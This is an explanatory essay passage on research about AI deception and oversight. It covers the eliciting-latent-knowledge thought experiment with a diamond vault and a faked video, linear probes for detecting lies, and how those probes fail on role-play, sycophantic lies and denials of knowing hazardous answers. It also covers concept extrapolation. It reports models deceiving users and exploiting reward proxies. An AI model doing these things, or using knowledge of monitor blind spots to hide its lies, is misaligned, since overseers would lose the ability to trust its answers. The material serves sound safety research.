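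His defenders reply that he never doubted a superintelligent machine would understand what people want. On their reading, the problem is that understanding people's wishes doesn't make a machine pursue them, just as a con artist can understand honesty without being honest. *Magical Categories* fits this reading only partly. It describes the problem of building a friendly AI as "one of communication—transmitting category boundaries", which suggests that teaching the concept was a large part of the difficulty.

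The two sides now disagree mostly about when a model learns the concept and whether its developers can use what it has learned. If a model understands "good" well enough while its developers can still shape its goals, they can use its judgments in training. A model trained by reward might instead settle on other goals first and understand people's wishes only later, when those goals are harder to change. Using the model's judgments as a reward also makes them a proxy, which a long search can exploit, as happened in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

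### Two reporters with the same training score

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes why it is hard to find out what a model knows. It imagines an AI system that uses many sensors and mechanical devices to run a vault protecting a diamond. A network called the predictor takes the video so far from a camera and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge whether the predicted video looks good, a second model learns to imitate their judgments, and the system searches for actions that are predicted to lead to good-looking videos.

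Such a search might find a plan in which a thief takes the diamond and leaves a picture of it in front of the camera. The predicted video would look perfect, even though the predictor must somehow have represented the tampering to predict the video correctly. More cameras would help, but a sufficiently sophisticated plan could tamper with those too.

Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a *reporter*, a part of the network that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People train it on simple situations where they are certain of the answer, hoping it will also answer truthfully when the video is misleading. But at least two different reporters would do equally well in training.

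The *direct translator* converts the predictor's model of the world into human terms. If the predictor represents what is at every point in space, the translator looks for the point that contains the diamond and checks whether that point is inside the vault. The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that answer.

| Situation | Is the diamond there? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
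|---|---|---|---|
| Training: nothing happens | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training: a thief visibly takes it | No | No | No |
| Later: a thief takes it and fakes the video | No | No | Yes |

Training compares the reporter only with the recorded answers, so it can't favour the translator over the simulator. Mistakes in those answers make it favour the simulator. If people label 10,000 situations and get 50 wrong because the video fooled them, the translator's answers will differ from 50 labels, while the simulator's will match them all. The simulator is also the more accurate model of how people produced the labels.

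Designers could penalise signs of simulation, such as a reporter working with many different predictors. A reporter that uses only the video should be able to do this, whereas a translator depends on the details of one predictor. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes such proposals and a general counterexample, a simulator so obfuscated that it passes the check. The center, where Christiano and colleagues worked, looks for methods that work even in the worst case. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* says the problem is unsolved by that standard, but that such situations may or may not come up in practice.

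The thought experiment is convincing about the limits of training scores, but it doesn't show which reporter a real network would learn. Direct translation might be simpler. The problem also covers only straightforward questions with unambiguous answers. Suppose someone asks whether anyone entered a data centre overnight, and an authorised cleaner did. If the person is asking about a break-in, "no" may be the helpful answer, so a translator would also need information about what the person meant.

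### Probes for truth and deception

Researchers can look for truth directly in a model's calculations. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A *linear probe* multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, as the spam filter does with words. Researchers train the weights on examples of honest and dishonest answers. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, which researchers often call a "truth direction".

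In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published deception probes that reached AUCs of 0.96 to 0.999, where 0.5 is chance, according to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026). They trained the probes on pairs of honest and dishonest instructions and on role-play, then tested them on more realistic situations, such as a model hiding insider trading. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) notes that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues cautioned the probes weren't yet robust.

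Later tests bear out that caution. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes on Google's Gemma 3 models with three sets of examples: instructed lies about facts, lies told in character, and answers that contradicted what the model otherwise appeared to believe. These are the AUCs for the largest model, with 27 billion parameters:

| Trained on | Tested on instructed lies | Tested on role-play | Tested on contradicted beliefs |
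|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Role-play | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Contradicted beliefs | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

An AUC of 0.15 means that the probe scored an honest answer as more deceptive than a lie about 85 percent of the time. The perfect scores on the diagonal are also less impressive than they look, because in 29 to 41 percent of the "deceptive" examples of instructed lying, the model answered correctly despite being told to lie. The probe flagged these examples as reliably as the real lies, so it was probably detecting the instruction. Kumar notes that it could also have been detecting an intention to deceive.

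*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) found different confusions using three tests. Each test reversed the usual connection between truth and something that tends to accompany it: how likely the answer is, what a character played by the model believes, or whether the answer follows instructions. In the instructions test, a model is told to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The probe is given a true answer in the wrong brackets, "(13)", and a false one in the right brackets, "[11]". Each of the eight earlier probes failed at least one test. A new probe, whose training examples included true answers that broke instructions, passed all three.

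A probe can fail even when the model has a general representation of truth. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of truth, including logical truths and facts about fictional worlds, in a model with 70 billion parameters. Each probe worked well on the other four kinds. But the probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. They did no better when the prompt told the model to act dishonestly, so that the user expected false statements. A single probe trained on all the kinds together did well on every one, which shows that the model had a direction covering them all, even though training on one kind didn't find it.

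*The Truth Was Never Gone* reaches a similar conclusion with models that gave false answers, including one rewarded for them during training. Probes trained only on obedient, truthful behaviour scored near zero at the model's final layer, while probes trained on a mixture of truthful and deceptive behaviour scored 1.000. This is encouraging if engineers can collect examples of every kind of lie that matters. But they have no examples of a future system's carefully planned deception, so they can't check whether a probe trained on today's lies would detect it.

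Ying and colleagues also found that pushing a model's activations along directions specific to one kind of truth made it more confident in correct answers, while pushing along the general truth direction made it slightly worse. The model may therefore represent truth in general without using that representation to choose an answer.

### Does a larger model make a better witness?

Model size has no consistent effect on how well probes transfer. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a best AUC of 0.706 on lies told in role-play, compared with 0.964 for Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe in a 70-billion-parameter model. The paper suggests size as an explanation, but the two studies also differed in other ways. In Kumar's experiments, probes generally transferred worse in larger models. For example, a probe trained on role-play had an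 AUC of 0.85 on contradicted beliefs in the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.22 in the largest.

Some of this fragility comes from narrow training data. When Kumar asked the models to write like pirates, poets or robots, the performance of probes in the largest model fell to chance. Training the probes on four such styles raised their average AUC on four others to 0.983. This is good evidence about style, but changing the style of a lie doesn't change what kind of lie it is, so this training doesn't fix the failures in the table.

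The way developers train a chatbot may also matter more than its size. Ying and colleagues compared chat models with the base models they were made from, which had learned only to continue text. In the 70-billion-parameter model, probes trained on ordinary truths scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies before the chat training and 0.62 after. Training a model to please users seems to have moved sycophantic lies further from other falsehoods, making them harder for these probes to detect.

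Lies about knowledge are particularly hard to detect. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) examined cases in which a model denied knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it had been shown to know. The wording doesn't reveal the lie, because an honest model that didn't know would also write "I do not know the answer." A standard probe had an AUC of 0.12 on these lies in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

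Al Zami and colleagues then compared the model's activations on 60 questions it could answer with those on 60 questions nobody could answer, such as unrecorded details about real places. They made the model give the same denial to all 120 so that only its knowledge would differ. The resulting direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials in two models and narrowly in a third, but not in the fourth.

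Across all the kinds of lie tested, the best of the six detectors caught at most 47 percent of lies in any model when set to flag 1 percent of honest answers. Suppose a company used that detector on 100,000 answers, of which 100 were lies. It would catch 47 lies and wrongly flag 999 honest answers, so about 95 percent of its alarms would be false. The detector could still help a team with time to check about a thousand flagged answers, but not one that wanted to block lies automatically.

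### What counts as deception?

A low score can also mean that the labels are wrong. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have examples they can confidently label as *strategic deception*, which means trying to create a false belief to achieve something.

Some researchers compare deception in models to deception in animals. A stick insect misleads predators through the shape of its body, an opossum plays dead by instinct, and a poker player bluffs because she expects the bluff to change what her opponent believes. A model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice behaves more like the opossum than the poker player, so a detector that works on it may not work on a model that plans its deception. To tell the two kinds of model apart, researchers would have to change what the model believes about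 the user and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

Role-play also makes deception hard to label. Researchers often get models to deceive by putting them in a story, and a model that plays a dishonest trader may be no more deceptive than an actor. A prompt may also change what a model believes for the rest of the conversation, in which case a false answer is an honest mistake. Smith and colleagues discuss labelling lies instead, meaning statements the model believes to be false, but this still requires knowing what the model believes.

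Von Klinski and colleagues avoid part of the problem by counting a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even if it fits the character the model is playing. So a model told to be a flat-earther lies when it denies that the earth is round. This definition is reasonable for a company that wants to catch false statements before users see them, but a company looking for hidden plans would want its detector to ignore the flat-earther. As with the four definitions of protest, neither way of treating role-play is more accurate in general, and the definition its makers choose limits how good a probe can be.

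### Extending a concept when it breaks down

Stuart Armstrong assumes that concepts will sometimes stop fitting, which he calls *model splintering* in his interview with AXRP. It happens when features that used to occur together no longer do, or when a better model of the world doesn't include an old concept. *Concept extrapolation* is the attempt to extend the concept to the new situation or model. He doesn't expect a unique answer every time. For example, the everyday idea of temperature has developed into both a physical quantity and an account of how warm things feel.

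Armstrong's simplest illustration resembles Hibbard's smiling faces. In a set of training pictures, every smiling face has the word "happy" written on it, and every other face has "sad". A system that can edit pictures can earn reward by writing "happy" on a sad face. Armstrong wants the system to notice that the face and the word no longer match, list the things its reward might have meant, and choose among them cautiously or ask.

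Engineers can build a simple version of this with a network that has two outputs. Suppose they have 100 labelled pictures in which face and word always match, and 1,000 unlabelled ones, 30 of which show a mismatch. Training minimises

L = L₁ + L₂ − λD,

where L₁ and L₂ are the losses of the two outputs on the labelled pictures, D measures how much the outputs disagree on the unlabelled ones, and λ sets the weight of that disagreement. If it works, one output follows the face and the other follows the word. The engineers show a person a smiling face marked "sad", ask which label is right, and keep the output that agrees with her. One answer settles all 30 cases. With eight candidate rules, three well-chosen questions could be enough, since each can rule out half of those left. The CoinRun agent that asked a person to choose between two pictures was using the same idea.

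The method depends heavily on the unlabelled pictures. Armstrong's example is a set of images with one handwritten digit above another, where both are zeros or both are ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a network could use hundreds, such as the upper left curve of one zero. Only new images show which of these distinctions matter. If a zero never appears above a one until the system is in use, nobody will have thought to ask about it. Whoever is asked must also know the answer, and she may not if the case is as new as Terri Schiavo's was.

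Armstrong believes that a system with a good model of the world would fairly easily find human happiness as an explanation for videos of happy people. The explanation "the videos themselves" would fit the reward better, but real people's happiness would be a much simpler alternative than, say, stock prices. He says he hasn't proved this, and that his mathematical framework is general enough to include both easy and impossible cases.

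### Do language models generalise values?

According to a 2026 argument, a concept can be extended to new situations in three ways. *Naive generalisation* applies the learned category unchanged, as the classifier that mistook snow for wolves did. *Guided generalisation* relies on people to notice and correct failures. In *explicit generalisation*, the system recognises that a situation is new, works out which features matter, and extends the concept much as a person would. On this view, language models are good at debating a case once somebody has described it, but they don't reliably notice when the description leaves out what matters, so they lack the ability to generalise explicitly.

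One informal test was based on Diogenes and his plucked fowl. The prompt described a man who grabs one of his "fellows" by the neck and argues that this small, pale and rather stupid individual isn't human, although he fits a definition based on upright posture and a lack of natural clothing. Claude answered that the individual was human. It noted the similarity to Diogenes's joke and recommended using a plucked bird instead, but didn't mention the possibility that the individual might be one. This is weak evidence because it comes from a single prompt, and the deliberately misleading wording would fool many people too.

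Critics replied that the model was given only a few misleading words, while the people in Plato's lecture room could see the chicken. A system that also received a picture would probably have got it right. Defenders of the argument accept this for the chicken but expect the same kind of failure elsewhere, because any description of a scene can leave something out. Another critic thought language models generalise worse than people, but by less than is often claimed. So far, developers have fixed one failure after another and new ones have kept appearing, so each side can cite the record in its favour.

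How to verify that a system has extended human values correctly is a harder question, because we can eventually check predictions about the physical world against observations, but we have no comparable measurement for values. The proposed answer is to develop a theory of good generalisation first and then build systems that follow it, so that engineers can test them and prove some of their properties in advance. Nobody has such a theory yet, and the proposal's supporters admit that work on it would probably make AI systems more capable in general as well as better at extending values.
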